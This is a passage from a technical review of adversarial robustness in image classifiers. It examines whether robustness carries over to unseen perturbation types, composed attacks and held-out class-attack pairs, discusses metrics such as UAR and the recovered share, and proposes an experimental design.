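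In a wider test, the same group trained networks on a single attack and tested them on twelve, including eight from ImageNet-UA, and found that protection was still incomplete. A network trained on L2 noise without the penalty kept 80.3% accuracy under the glitch attack and 70.9% under the wood attack, but only 0.8% under StAdv. Its accuracy averaged 44.3% over the twelve attacks, and adding the penalty raised the average to 48.9%.

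Against an attacker who could pick the best of the twelve for each image, accuracy rose only from 0.1% to 5.9%. The best network reached 8.4%. It was trained on L-infinity attacks with a penalty based on random noise, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 85.5% to 78.0%. An attacker with enough types to choose from could therefore still defeat all of these networks on more than nine images in ten.

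### New types and held-out pairs

A new perturbation type is a harder test than a held-out pair of class and type. With a held-out pair, the network has already been trained on the same perturbation type in other classes. A network trained only on L2 noise and then tested on StAdv has had no training on StAdv in any class. The failures in this section therefore don't refute the view that robustness carries over between classes.

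A new type can also allow larger changes. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 permits a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 common in these experiments. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal's measurements of variation in 315 saved networks reflect this difference. They looked for the smallest factor by which the variation under one type of noise must be multiplied to cover the variation under a larger set of changes in every case. Going from L2 noise to L2 or L-infinity noise required a factor of 16.12, while going from L-infinity noise to the same two types required a factor of 1.00. Part of the apparent failure to carry over between types is therefore a failure to withstand larger changes, whereas the budget stays the same for a held-out pair of perturbation and class.

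However, the mathematics is of limited help with held-out pairs. Dai and colleagues show that their limiting function $s$ need not exist if the training set of changes contains only the clean image, as it does for every unattacked class. A sufficiently flexible network could keep its outputs steady around pictures of cats but let them vary widely around pictures of trucks. This is impossible if the features are linear, because a given perturbation then moves them by the same amount in every picture, so training that steadies them around cats steadies them equally around trucks. For a deep network, how well robustness carries over between classes depends on how similarly the network responds to small changes around different pictures, which a test on a new perturbation type does not measure.

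## The view that combinations must be trained for or built in

Proponents of the fourth view argue that a network that withstands two perturbations separately, such as blur and noise, often fails when an image has both, unless the network was trained on such combinations or its architecture is designed to handle them. Most of their evidence concerns combined perturbations, so it bears only indirectly on pairs of class and perturbation left out of training.

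### Training on single corruptions

In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures with at most one corruption each and tested them on compositions of several corruptions. The six corruptions were a contrast change, blur, random noisy pixels, inverted colours, a quarter turn and a swirl, so each training picture had seven versions, including the unaltered original. The order of corruptions matters because blurring a noisy picture smears the noise, whereas noise added after the blur stays sharp. The test therefore covered all 30 ordered pairs and a sample of longer sequences, 160 compositions in total. The severity of each corruption was fixed, and there was no attacker.

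The simplest of their three approaches was ordinary training on all seven versions. Another added a contrastive loss, which rewards the network for representing two versions of the same picture alike:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_r, z_s)/\tau)}{\sum_{z'} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_r, z')/\tau)}$$

Here $z_r$ and $z_s$ are the network's internal representations of one picture under corruptions $r$ and $s$, and $z'$ runs over the representations of all versions of the other pictures in the batch. $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two representations point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls as $z_r$ and $z_s$ move closer to each other and farther from the representations of other pictures.

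The last approach was modular. Mason and colleagues trained a network on clean pictures and froze its weights. For each corruption, they then inserted a block of layers and trained it to turn the representation of a corrupted picture into that of the clean original. They chose each block's position by briefly training a block at every possible position and keeping the most accurate. In the test, a picture with inverted colours and blur passed through both the inversion block and the blur block.

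Ordinary training, contrastive training and a modular network all came close to clean accuracy under a single corruption on handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 and photographs of 388 people's faces. Ordinary training stayed far above chance with two corruptions and did fairly well with three, but rarely beat chance with five or six. The contrastive loss helped only slightly. The modular network had the highest average accuracy in every comparison except pairs of corruptions on faces, where contrastive training did marginally better.

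Lost information explains part of the decline, since nobody can fully restore a blurred picture. But inverting colours and rotating a picture lose no information, and networks that had learned each corruption still could not fully combine them. Even on such pairs, neither ordinary nor contrastive training reached clean accuracy.

The comparison favours the modular network, however, because the researchers gave only that network information about which corruptions were present. Its results also varied a lot between training runs. Mason and colleagues ran each experiment three times and based their main charts on the run they considered most instructive. In another run, the modular network did substantially worse on faces. The researchers traced most of this variation to the position of the blocks, which hardly affected accuracy on single corruptions but strongly affected accuracy on compositions.

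A second modular design chained together separate networks, each trained to undo one corruption in the image itself. It did relatively poorly on two or three corruptions but often beat every other method on longer sequences. Splitting a network into modules therefore isn't a complete solution, and performance depends heavily on where each module works.

### Invariance that does not extend to compositions

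Mason and colleagues had expected the contrastive loss to help more, since many methods for handling unfamiliar data encourage invariance. To find out why it didn't, they adapted Madan and colleagues' invariance score and computed two versions of it for each unit in the network's last hidden layer:

$$I_e = 1 - (\max_i a_i - \min_i a_i), \qquad I_c = 1 - \min_i |a_i - a_{\mathrm{comp}}|$$

The $a_i$ are the unit's rescaled average activities for its preferred class, on clean pictures and under each single corruption, and $a_{\mathrm{comp}}$ is its activity under the composition. In the worked example, a unit's activity is 1.000 on clean pictures and barely changes after a contrast change (0.998) or blur (0.955), but it falls to 0.638 after both. The unit's score for single corruptions, $I_e$, is 0.955, but its score for the composition, $I_c$, is 0.683.

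On handwritten characters, accuracy on compositions correlated strongly with $I_c$ but not meaningfully with $I_e$. The two scores were weakly or negatively correlated, so a network that was more invariant to single corruptions was not reliably more invariant to their compositions. Results on the other datasets were mostly similar, although $I_e$ rose with accuracy under ordinary training on CIFAR-10.

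This is weaker evidence against invariance than it may seem, because the contrastive loss raised $I_e$ only slightly, and a large increase might have a different effect. Some forms of invariance do extend beyond the perturbations used in training, as Dai and colleagues found with their penalty on changes in a network's outputs.

### An attacker who splits the budget

Mason and colleagues applied every added corruption at full strength, so longer compositions also changed the picture more. Tramèr and Boneh, who proved that robustness to one perturbation type can conflict with robustness to another, avoided this problem by designing an affine adversary, which divides one budget between two types. For each picture, it picks a share $\beta$ between 0 and 1, then combines a change of the first type at $\beta$ times its full budget with a change of the second at $1-\beta$ times its full budget.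 If the two types are noise and rotation, $\beta = 0.5$ gives the attacker half the full budget for each.

If the classifier is linear and both types are Lp noise, mixing gains the attacker nothing. The damage to the classifier's score is then proportional to the budget. If the full budgets lower the score by at most $D_1$ and $D_2$, a mixture lowers it by at most

$$\beta D_1 + (1-\beta) D_2 \le \max(D_1, D_2)$$

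so one of the pure attacks is always at least as strong. The same holds for a network that behaves linearly within the allowed distance of each picture.

For example, suppose a classifier computes $2x_0 + x_1$ from two features and answers $+1$, the correct label, if the result exceeds 0.85. A picture with $x_0 = 0.5$ and $x_1 = 0.2$ scores 1.2, which is 0.35 above the threshold. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.1 lowers both features by 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.3. An L1 attacker with a budget of 0.15 lowers only $x_0$, by 0.15, which also lowers the score by 0.3. Combining the two attacks at half strength lowers the score by 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3, so the answer stays correct.

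The inequality can fail for spatial changes. Suppose the second attacker can swap $x_0$ with the pixel at any of ten positions, counting its own. One of these holds $x_1$, and the other eight hold pixels of value 0.5 that the classifier ignores. The most harmful swap is with $x_1$, which gives a score of $2 \times 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.9$, still above the threshold. If $x_1$ is the nearest neighbour, this swap needs a range of only two positions, a fifth of the budget. The other four fifths allows L-infinity noise of 0.08, which lowers the score by another 0.24 to 0.66. The classifier now gives the wrong answer, though neither attack could cause this alone. The inequality fails here because the spatial attack does all its damage with a fifth of its budget.

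Tramèr and Boneh proved that on their artificial distribution this mixture is strictly stronger than a choice between the two attacks, for any linear classifier that gives every feature a positive weight and the strong feature the largest weight. They then tested networks that had been trained on whichever of two attacks was worse for each picture, but never trained on mixtures. The table shows robust accuracy in percent.

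| Dataset | Perturbation types | Attacker picks one type | Attacker may mix them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity, rotation and shift | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, rotation and shift | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

Tramèr and Boneh consider the 3-point drop for the two kinds of noise consistent with their linear result. The drops of 10 and 21 points for noise combined with spatial changes are the most direct evidence from attacks for the fourth view, because the networks had trained on both types of perturbation and the attacker's budget was no larger. Even so, the CIFAR-10 network kept about 85% of its robust accuracy under the mixture. The true figure may be lower, since the attack tried random rotations and shifts instead of searching for the best ones.

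Training can't always close such a gap. For one setting of their distribution, Tramèr and Boneh constructed a non-linear classifier with at most 35% error against an attacker who must choose between L-infinity and L1 noise. An attacker who can mix them can use a third of the L1 budget to set the strong feature to zero and two thirds of the L-infinity budget to shift the average of every weak feature to zero. The altered picture then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing, whatever its training or architecture.

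### Attacks in sequence

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, studied a stronger attacker, who applies up to six changes in sequence, each with its own full budget. Five alter hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast, and the sixth adds L-infinity noise. The attack sets the strength of each change with a form of PGD. For rotation, for example, it repeatedly adjusts the angle in the direction that raises the network's loss, while keeping the angle within the allowed range.

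The attack must also choose an order, and six changes allow 720. Instead of trying them all, Hsiung and colleagues start with a table of weights in which $z_{ij}$ is the weight of change $j$ at place $i$ in the sequence. Every row and column sums to 1. They use the weights to build a series of blended pictures:

$$x^{(i)} = \sum_j z_{ij} \, A_j(x^{(i-1)}; \delta_j)$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the original and $A_j$ applies change $j$ with strength $\delta_j$. If the first row gives rotation a weight of 0.7 and hue 0.3, the first blend is 70% rotated picture and 30% recoloured picture. The final blend varies smoothly with the weights, so the gradient of the loss shows which weights to raise. After each update, the algorithm rescales the rows and columns until they again sum to 1, and a standard matching method converts the table into a definite order. The blends only guide this choice. The attack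 itself applies the changes one at a time.

The order of the changes affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on L-infinity noise kept 10.8% accuracy under all six changes in random order, but 3.7% when the algorithm chose the order.

Generalised adversarial training uses this composite attack instead of the usual single-type attack. Because training from scratch was unstable, Hsiung and colleagues started from a network already trained on L-infinity noise. The table compares percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the algorithm chooses the order of the attacks during testing.

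| Training | Clean | Five changes, without noise | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 95.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity noise | 87.0 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| Composite, random order | 82.3 | 66.0 | 18.8 |
| Composite, chosen order | 82.1 | 66.6 | 21.8 |

Training on L-infinity noise alone halves accuracy under the five other changes, while composite training more than triples that reduced accuracy. Choosing the order of the changes during training adds 3 points of accuracy under the full attack, but increases training time from 16 to 28 hours on eight graphics processors.

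Results on ImageNet suggest that tests with single perturbations can miss the benefit of composite training. Under a change of hue alone, the network with composite training scored 51.0% and the one trained without any attacks scored 50.9%. When Hsiung and colleagues added changes in saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast, the scores fell to 38.9% and 21.1%. With L-infinity noise as well, they fell to 11.8% and zero. These last figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the method can be robust to any combination of the tested attacks. Part of the decline, though, comes from the larger total change to the image.

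The experiments show that training on compositions helps, but not that it is necessary, because none of the networks in the main comparison had trained on the five colour, lighting and rotation changes one at a time. A network trained that way might have done nearly as well as one trained on compositions, or much worse. The difference would measure how much robustness is lost when a network trained only on single changes faces them in combination.

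### Newer work on modular designs

A network built to handle new combinations would not need training on every one. Camposampiero and colleagues tested this approach in 2025 on clean pictures of objects with new combinations of attributes such as shape and colour. One design used a separate network for each attribute. A more efficient design, the attribute invariant network, gave each attribute its own first layer and final classifier but shared all the layers in between. Errors in predicting colour therefore can't alter the first layer used for shape. The table shows percentage accuracy on new combinations for four of the six datasets.

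| Dataset | Standard network | Attribute invariant network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |

The smaller design adds 6 to 16% to the number of weights, compared with 300 to 600% for separate networks. Both do much better than the standard network, but they still get about half the new combinations wrong on CLEVR and Cars3D. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes generalisation to new combinations as elusive even for models designed for it. Representing each factor separately may not be enough. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls the evidence mixed for the common assumption that it is, since many image-generating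 models still fail to combine the factors.

The benefit of modularity also depends on how a network learns. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* compares a modular network with a single network on a series of tasks. The two performed about equally when their internal representations had many dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the modular network better organised what it had learned, sharing more between similar tasks and keeping dissimilar ones apart.

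A network might also become modular without anyone designing it that way. *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) proposes an index of how consistently a network's internal representations respond when one component of the input changes. The index is estimated by copying internal activity from one input to another and observing the effect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi prove that if the index is at least $M$ on the training data, the extra loss of performance on new combinations is at most proportional to $1 - M$, apart from statistical error. The guarantee is useful only if the constant of proportionality is small. The index suits held-out pairs of attack and class well, because a network that responded to an attack in the same way on cats and trucks would score highly. Applying it to attacks would require a version for worst-case changes, since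 an attacker looks for a picture on which the response differs.

### From compositions to held-out pairs

The strict form of the fourth view is wrong about held-out pairs, because Losch and colleagues' standard networks gained robustness on classes never attacked in training. It is also wrong about compositions, because models with ordinary training handled many pairs of corruptions far better than chance. Both results fit a weaker form of the view, in which some robustness to new combinations arises on its own, but much less than training on those combinations would give.

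Poor results on composed perturbations don't imply equally poor results on held-out pairs of perturbation and class. Composed perturbations interact in the image. A swirl applied to a blurred picture acts on pixels that the blur has already changed, and the result may look like nothing in the training set. Because a class is not an operation on the picture, a held-out pair involves only one change.

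Class and perturbation can still interact through the network, because an attacker tailors each change to the image and its class. A fixed corruption, such as blurring a truck, involves no such interaction. A held-out pair is therefore harder in this respect than a new pairing of class and fixed corruption, though it is easier in another respect than a composition.

Training on every combination is also more practical for pairs of perturbation and class than for compositions of perturbations. Six perturbation types applied to ten classes make 60 pairs, and a developer could train on all of them. The same six types form 1,950 ordered sequences of two or more, before counting classes or strengths. Developers therefore have a much stronger reason to build in robustness to new compositions than to new pairs.

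A natural test for held-out pairs would be to train one of Mason and colleagues' blocks on attacked cats and then use it on attacked trucks. If the block restored the trucks' representations, the network would have learned a repair that does not depend on class. But an adversarial perturbation, unlike inverted colours, has no single inverse, and an attacker who knows the weights can compute a new perturbation through the block. The test would therefore have to use attacks on the complete network, including the block, or it would overstate how much robustness carries over.

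## How to measure carry-over

The first two views disagree partly because they measure carry-over differently. When Losch and colleagues attacked only cats during training, the network reached 37.8% robust accuracy on the nine other CIFAR-10 classes. That looks like a lot of carry-over, since a network without adversarial training gets about 0%. But full adversarial training gives the same nine classes 71.8%, so the cat-only run recovered only about 53% of that. Deer, one of the nine classes, reached just 16% in the cat-only run.

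### Reading the table by row and by column

Losch and colleagues do not calculate how much robustness each run recovered, but their published accuracies are enough to work it out:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{mean robust accuracy on the unattacked classes}}{\text{mean on the same classes under full adversarial training}}$$

When car is the attacked class, the share is 17.1 / 66.9, or about 26%. Both means have to cover the same classes, since some classes are harder than others.

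The left half of this table shows the formula's result for each run. The right half uses the columns of the original table instead. For each class, it compares accuracy when another class was attacked to accuracy under full training. All figures are percentages, calculated from the rounded accuracies that Losch and colleagues published.

| Class | Nine others, when only this class is attacked | Nine others, full training | Share recovered | This class, when another is attacked (range) | This class, full training | Share recovered (average) |
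|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 25.7 | 67.8 | 38 | 27–41 | 77 | 43 |
| Car | 17.1 | 66.9 | 26 | 35–62 | 85 | 65 |
| Bird | 34.3 | 70.4 | 49 | 9–28 | 53 | 35 |
| Cat | 37.8 | 71.8 | 53 | 3–12 | 41 | 17 |
| Deer | 34.2 | 69.7 | 49 | 6–16 | 60 | 18 |
| Dog | 34.9 | 70.4 | 50 | 9–25 | 53 | 35 |
| Frog | 28.4 | 67.8 | 42 | 8–30 | 77 | 27 |
| Horse | 27.3 | 67.6 | 40 | 32–50 | 79 | 52 |
| Ship | 24.5 | 67.3 | 36 | 24–41 | 81 | 40 |
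| Truck | 21.9 | 67.3 | 33 | 35–56 | 81 | 60 |

Of the 90 held-out combinations in the ten runs, 33 have robust accuracy below 20%, while no class falls below 41% under full training. These 33 all belong to five animal classes: cat, deer, bird, dog and frog. Cars recover 65% of their robustness on average and cats only 17%, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst choice of attacked class. The average over all 90 combinations is about 29%, or 42% of what full training gives, which seems to support the carry-over view but does not show these differences between classes.

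### Why the weakest class matters

An average over classes describes an attacker who picks test pictures at random, but real attackers can pick the class. In the cat run, they would pick deer, which the network gets wrong 84% of the time under attack. An attacker who has the network's weights can find the weakest class by trying the attack on a few pictures from each. Accuracy under attack on the weakest class is between 3% and 16% across the ten runs, compared with 41% for full training, so none of them would give a developer a secure classifier for a tenth of the effort.

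The figure for the weakest class is also the least reliable. Losch and colleagues used 900 of CIFAR-10's 1,000 test pictures per class for the final test, so a measured accuracy of 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is good enough. ImageNet-200 leaves only about 45 pictures per class. If the true robust accuracy were 20% for every class, the lowest class would typically still have only two or three correct pictures out of 45, or 4 to 7%, by chance. On datasets with many classes, researchers need more test pictures per class, or they could report the average accuracy of the weakest tenth of classes.

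### Clean accuracy and difficulty

Robust accuracy counts a picture as a failure if the network gets it wrong even without an attack. A network can therefore improve its robust accuracy just by recognising more clean pictures. To remove this effect, Losch and colleagues used the attack defence rate, the share of correctly classified pictures on which AutoAttack fails:

$$\text{attack defence rate} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

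Full adversarial training has a robust accuracy of 69.0% and a clean accuracy of 89.2% over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, a rate of 77%. For the cat run, the rate is 39.0 / 91.0, or 43%. Losch and colleagues plotted the rate for their experiments with several attacked classes, and hard classes again protected the others best on all three datasets. The advantage of hard classes is therefore not a by-product of better clean accuracy.

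The defence rate has the opposite bias, because misclassifying difficult clean pictures can raise a network's score. Suppose a network correctly classifies only the easier half of the clean pictures and withstands attacks on 90% of those. Its defence rate is 90%, higher than that of full adversarial training, but its robust accuracy is only 45%. A fairer comparison between two networks would use only the pictures that both classify correctly when clean.

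The effect of class difficulty is harder to remove. Dividing by the result of full training helps, because a partly trained network is then not penalized for failing on cats that full training doesn't protect either. Difficulty under full training also does not fully predict which classes gain least. Deer reach 60% under full training, more than birds or dogs, but they recover only 18% of this when another class is attacked, whereas birds and dogs recover 35% of theirs.

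But a class can have a low recovered share even if the underlying skill carried over to it as well as to other classes. Suppose the correct class's score exceeds the next-highest score by a margin spread evenly between 0 and 10 for pictures of cars, and between 0 and 2.5 for cats. After full training, an attack can reduce any margin by 1, so 90% of cars and 60% of cats are still classified correctly. After partial training, it can reduce any margin by 2, so the figures fall to 80% and 20%. The recovered share is then 80/90, or 89%, for cars and 20/60, or 33%, for cats, even though partial training limits the attack equally well on both.

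The recovered share is therefore a good measure of how much protection a class has lost, but a poor guide to the cause. To study that, researchers could measure how far an attack moves the network's outputs on each class. Dai and colleagues' penalties already use this distance, but they average it over all images. Testing each class at several budgets would also help, because cats would score above the bottom of the scale if the budget were small enough.

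### When the perturbation gives away the class

The choice of classes to attack can create a clue that distorts the result. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues demonstrated this with ordinary image transformations in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* (2020). They trained networks on photographs of faces and on ImageNet, transforming images from only some categories. They used a single transformation for each network, such as blur, noise or a quarter turn, with all the dataset's categories as possible answers.

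When very few categories were transformed in training, the networks recognised transformed pictures of those categories almost perfectly, better than when every category had been transformed. They did badly on transformed pictures of the other categories, mostly mistaking them for one of the few transformed categories. Zaidi and colleagues infer that the networks used the transformation itself to identify the category. If all blurred faces in training belong to three people, blur strongly suggests that a face belongs to one of them. As the number of transformed categories rose, accuracy on transformed pictures fell for those categories and improved for the others.

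Other research on generalisation treats this as a separate problem. *An Analysis of Model Robustness* (2025) distinguishes spurious correlations, such as a background colour that goes with a particular shape in training, from shifts to attribute values absent from training. *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions* (Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) describes how a simple spurious correlation can make a network rely less on more complex features that would keep working, so that it fails dramatically when the correlation no longer holds.

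A clue of this kind would produce the bias towards the attacked class that seems to appear in Losch and colleagues' single-class runs. Their design may strengthen this effect, because they attacked every picture of the attacked class every time it came up, while Zaidi and colleagues showed the selected categories in clean form half the time. But adversarial perturbations differ from picture to picture, which may make them a less obvious clue than blur.

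Researchers can detect the clue by recording which wrong labels the classifier gives, such as "cat" for most attacked trucks in the cat run. Accuracy on a single class isn't enough to detect it, because a classifier that answers "truck" to every picture is 100% accurate on attacked trucks.

Even without a clue, the split affects the main result, which is twice as high for the cat run as for the car run. CIFAR-10 has only ten single-class splits, so Losch and colleagues could run them all, but there are 252 ways to choose five classes to attack. They added attacked classes from hardest to easiest, so the classes left for the test became easier as the attacked set grew. Zaidi and colleagues also added categories to an existing set, which reduces random variation between set sizes, but they picked the categories at random. A design that holds out each class equally often would avoid both problems.

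### Budgets and the UAR score

Budgets match automatically for a held-out pair of perturbation and class, but not when researchers compare perturbation types, because the types may have no common unit. For example, to find out whether robustness to L2 noise carries over between classes better than robustness to rotation, researchers have to compare an L2 length with an angle.

Kang and colleagues used their own data to show how testing a narrow range of budgets can mislead. They deliberately left out the smallest budgets for L1 noise, JPEG and elastic deformation, and the largest ones for L-infinity and L2 noise. In the reduced results, L1 looked like a stronger attack than L-infinity, L2 or JPEG, and training on the other types seemed to give almost no protection against elastic deformation. Both effects disappeared with the full range of budgets, where training on other types did protect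 networks against weak elastic attacks. A narrow range can just as easily make carry-over look stronger than it is. In their later benchmark study, a network trained on L2 noise seemed to resist elastic deformation well at small budgets but failed at large ones.

The benchmark's score, called Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness or UAR, therefore combines several budgets. For an attack $A$ and a network $M$, it is

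$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)$ is the network's accuracy under the attack at budget $\epsilon_k$. $\mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)$, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy at that budget that Kang and colleagues achieved by training on the same attack. The training budget may differ from the test budget, because training at a different budget sometimes gives higher accuracy.

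Suppose the six ATA values are 80, 75, 65, 50, 35 and 20, and a network that has never trained on the attack scores 70, 55, 35, 15, 5 and 0. The sums are 325 and 180, so the network's UAR is 100 × 180/325, or about 55. Averaging the six separate ratios would give 43. UAR gives less weight to the largest budgets, where even the best network scores so low that a difference of a point or two would change the ratio a lot.

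To make all attacks about equally strong, Kang and colleagues repeatedly doubled each attack's budget from a lower limit to an upper one. At the lower limit, a network trained on the attack loses at most about 3 points of accuracy. The upper limit is where that network's accuracy falls below 25% or the pictures start to confuse people, whichever comes first. This gave ten candidate budgets for the Gabor attack, from 6.25 to 3,200. The researchers then picked the six whose ATA values came closest to those for L-infinity noise. Others can reuse the published values, so scoring a new defence against an attack takes six tests and no adversarial training.

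The recovered share for the single-class runs applies the same idea to classes instead of attacks, at a single budget. A combined version would sum a held-out class's accuracy over several budgets and divide it by the same sum for a fully trained network. The two networks should have the same architecture. Kang and colleagues recommend using their ResNet-50 values for every ImageNet network so that scores are comparable, but then a better architecture can raise the score even if carry-over stays the same.

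Zero carry-over on this scale corresponds to the score of a network without adversarial training, which is above zero because such a network still classifies some attacked pictures correctly. On ImageNet-UA's held-out attacks, it scores 14.0 on average. L2 training raises the average to 50.7, which is only about 43% of the way from 14.0 to 100.

Omran and Schiele also proposed a metric for systematic robustness in 2022, but the abstract that announces it doesn't define it.

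### Attacks that are new only in name

Two perturbation types with different names can allow many of the same changes. If an attacker can change each of $n$ values by at most $\epsilon$, the L2 length of the whole change is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. A network that resists every L2 change up to length $r$ on a picture therefore also resists every L-infinity change up to $r/\sqrt{n}$. For CIFAR-10 and an L2 budget of 0.5, this limit is about 0.009, or 2.3/255. After training with that L2 budget, an L-infinity test at 2/255 would include only changes that the training already allowed, while a test at the usual 8/255 would include many that it did not.

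This overlap matters for one of the main results against the type-bound view. Kang and colleagues found that L2 training protects networks against L-infinity noise almost as well as L-infinity training does. They compared L2 budgets from 300 to 4,800 with L-infinity budgets from 1 to 16, doubling both at each step. Their pictures have 150,528 values, and an L2 budget covers every L-infinity change up to that budget divided by the square root of this number, about 388. An L2 budget of 300 therefore covers every L-infinity change up to 0.77. In each comparison, the L2 network had trained against a set that included all L-infinity noise up to about 77% of the other network's budget. Its slightly lower accuracy under L-infinity attacks is roughly what one would expect from this overlap, even if no robustness carried over from one type to the other.

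The same explanation applies to part of the L1 results. No pixel value can change by more than 255, so an L1 change of size $s$ has an L2 length of at most $\sqrt{255s}$. The largest L2 budget therefore allows every change that the four smallest of Kang and colleagues' seven L1 budgets allow.

An attack is also not really new if it uses a new algorithm to produce a type of perturbation already used in training, as most of the unseen attacks in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* do. Researchers could check for overlap between test and training perturbations by measuring every successful test perturbation with the norm used in training, and reporting separately how many fall within the training budget.

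### Weak attacks and failed training

A weak attack may overstate a network's robustness more for some perturbation types than for others. Kang and colleagues used 50 attack steps in testing and 10 in training. For elastic deformation, which is harder to optimise, they used 100 in testing and 30 in training, and still were not confident that the attack had found the worst deformations. A difference in measured robustness between noise and deformation can therefore be partly due to one attack being better optimised than the other.

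Training can also make a particular attack stop working, as in the catastrophic overfitting that Losch reported for some single-step runs. A single-step attack computes the gradient at or near the image and jumps in a direction that increases the loss. If the loss keeps rising along that line, the jump ends at a harmful image. But the training loss can also fall because the network changes so that the loss along the line rises at first and drops again before the end of the jump. The attack then skips the harmful images and lands on a harmless one. Further training doesn't correct the problem, because the measured loss is low.

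Losch and colleagues found a similar collapse with several attack steps. When they attacked only the hardest tenth of the training images, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, robust accuracy fell to 0% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Using ten steps of 1/255 reduced the problem but did not remove it. The collapse did not occur when they attacked a random tenth or the easiest tenth, so neither the number of attacked images nor the L-infinity norm can be the whole cause.

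A researcher could misread these runs in two ways. If they tested with only the training attack, they might report high robustness for a network that has none. AutoAttack gives the correct figure of 0%, but they might then wrongly conclude that robustness does not carry over from hard images to others, when the network had no robustness to carry over. Before interpreting a low score on a held-out combination, researchers should check that the network withstands the same attack on the combinations it trained on.

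The single-class L2 runs pass this check, with 50 to 94% robust accuracy on the attacked class. Losch and colleagues' L-infinity experiments split the data by image, so they provide no such evidence about carry-over between classes for that norm.

### A full test of held-out pairs

A test of systematic adversarial robustness in the strict sense would train one network on several classes and perturbation types, but withhold some pairs of class and type. The types should overlap as little as possible, for example L2 noise, rotation, colour shifts, elastic deformation and fog. With these five types, the ten classes of CIFAR-10 give 50 pairs. The first network would train on each class without one of the types, with each type missing from two classes. Four more networks would shift the assignment by one type each time, so that each of the 50 pairs is withheld exactly once. Each network would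 also see every class unperturbed and under the other four types, so no type would point to a single class.

This design has a complication that the single-class runs avoid. Suppose a network has trained on trucks under rotation, colour shifts, elastic deformation and fog, and on eight other classes under L2 noise. If it resists L2 noise on trucks, it may have learned this from the other classes, or from the other attacks on trucks. To tell these apart, researchers would need a control network that trains on the same four types and never on L2 noise in any class. The share recovered for class $c$ and type $t$ is then

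$$R_{c,t} = \frac{a_{\text{withheld}} - a_{\text{absent}}}{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{absent}}}$$

Each $a$ is the robust accuracy for class $c$ under type $t$. The network for $a_{\text{withheld}}$ trains on everything except that pair and the pairs withheld from other classes, the network for $a_{\text{absent}}$ trains without type $t$ altogether, and the network for $a_{\text{full}}$ trains on everything. Suppose that for trucks under L2 noise, $a_{\text{withheld}}$ is 65%, $a_{\text{absent}}$ is 50% and $a_{\text{full}}$ is 80%. Training on the noise with other classes has then recovered half of the missing 30 points. Dividing 65 by 80 would give 81%, but this would count protection that comes from the other attacks as carry-over between classes. With a single perturbation type and an $a_{\text{absent}}$ of zero, the formula reduces to the share calculated for the single-class runs.

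Test attacks must be adapted to the finished network. The attacker should know the network's weights and any added defence, use more steps than the attack used in training, restart from several random points, and include a method that doesn't rely on gradients. Each picture should be scored only by the most successful attack on it. Each perturbation type must also be tested at several budgets, chosen by how much they reduce the accuracy of a network trained on that type.

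Researchers must choose every setting without looking at the withheld pairs. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, makes a similar complaint that some methods for rejecting unfamiliar pictures are tuned separately for each unfamiliar dataset, although a deployed system must use one setting for everything. Losch and colleagues' best result for the cat run, 42.9% with TRADES, is open to this objection because they picked the weight $\beta$ that worked best on the unattacked classes. The effect is probably small, since three of the four weights they tried gave between 41.8% and 42.9%.

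The results should include the robust accuracy of every pair, the most common wrong labels and the variation between repeated runs. Spratling warns that improving one kind of robustness may reduce another, and that nobody will notice if the test covers only one kind. He criticises RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, because it measures several kinds of accuracy but ranks models by one. An average over 50 pairs could also hide a loss of robustness in some of them.

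The test would need 36 networks, with three runs each of five networks for the withheld pairs, five controls, one fully trained network and one trained without attacks. That is three times the number behind the single-class table, but still feasible for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10. Withholding more pairs in further runs would show how many combinations a network must be trained on before it can handle the rest, which is the central question for the fourth view.

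Existing experiments each cover part of this design. Losch and colleagues used strong attacks, but only one perturbation type per network. Omran and Schiele withheld pairs but did not use an attacker. Tramèr and Boneh trained single networks on several perturbation types, as did Mason and colleagues, but both groups applied them to every class.

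## What makes robustness carry over

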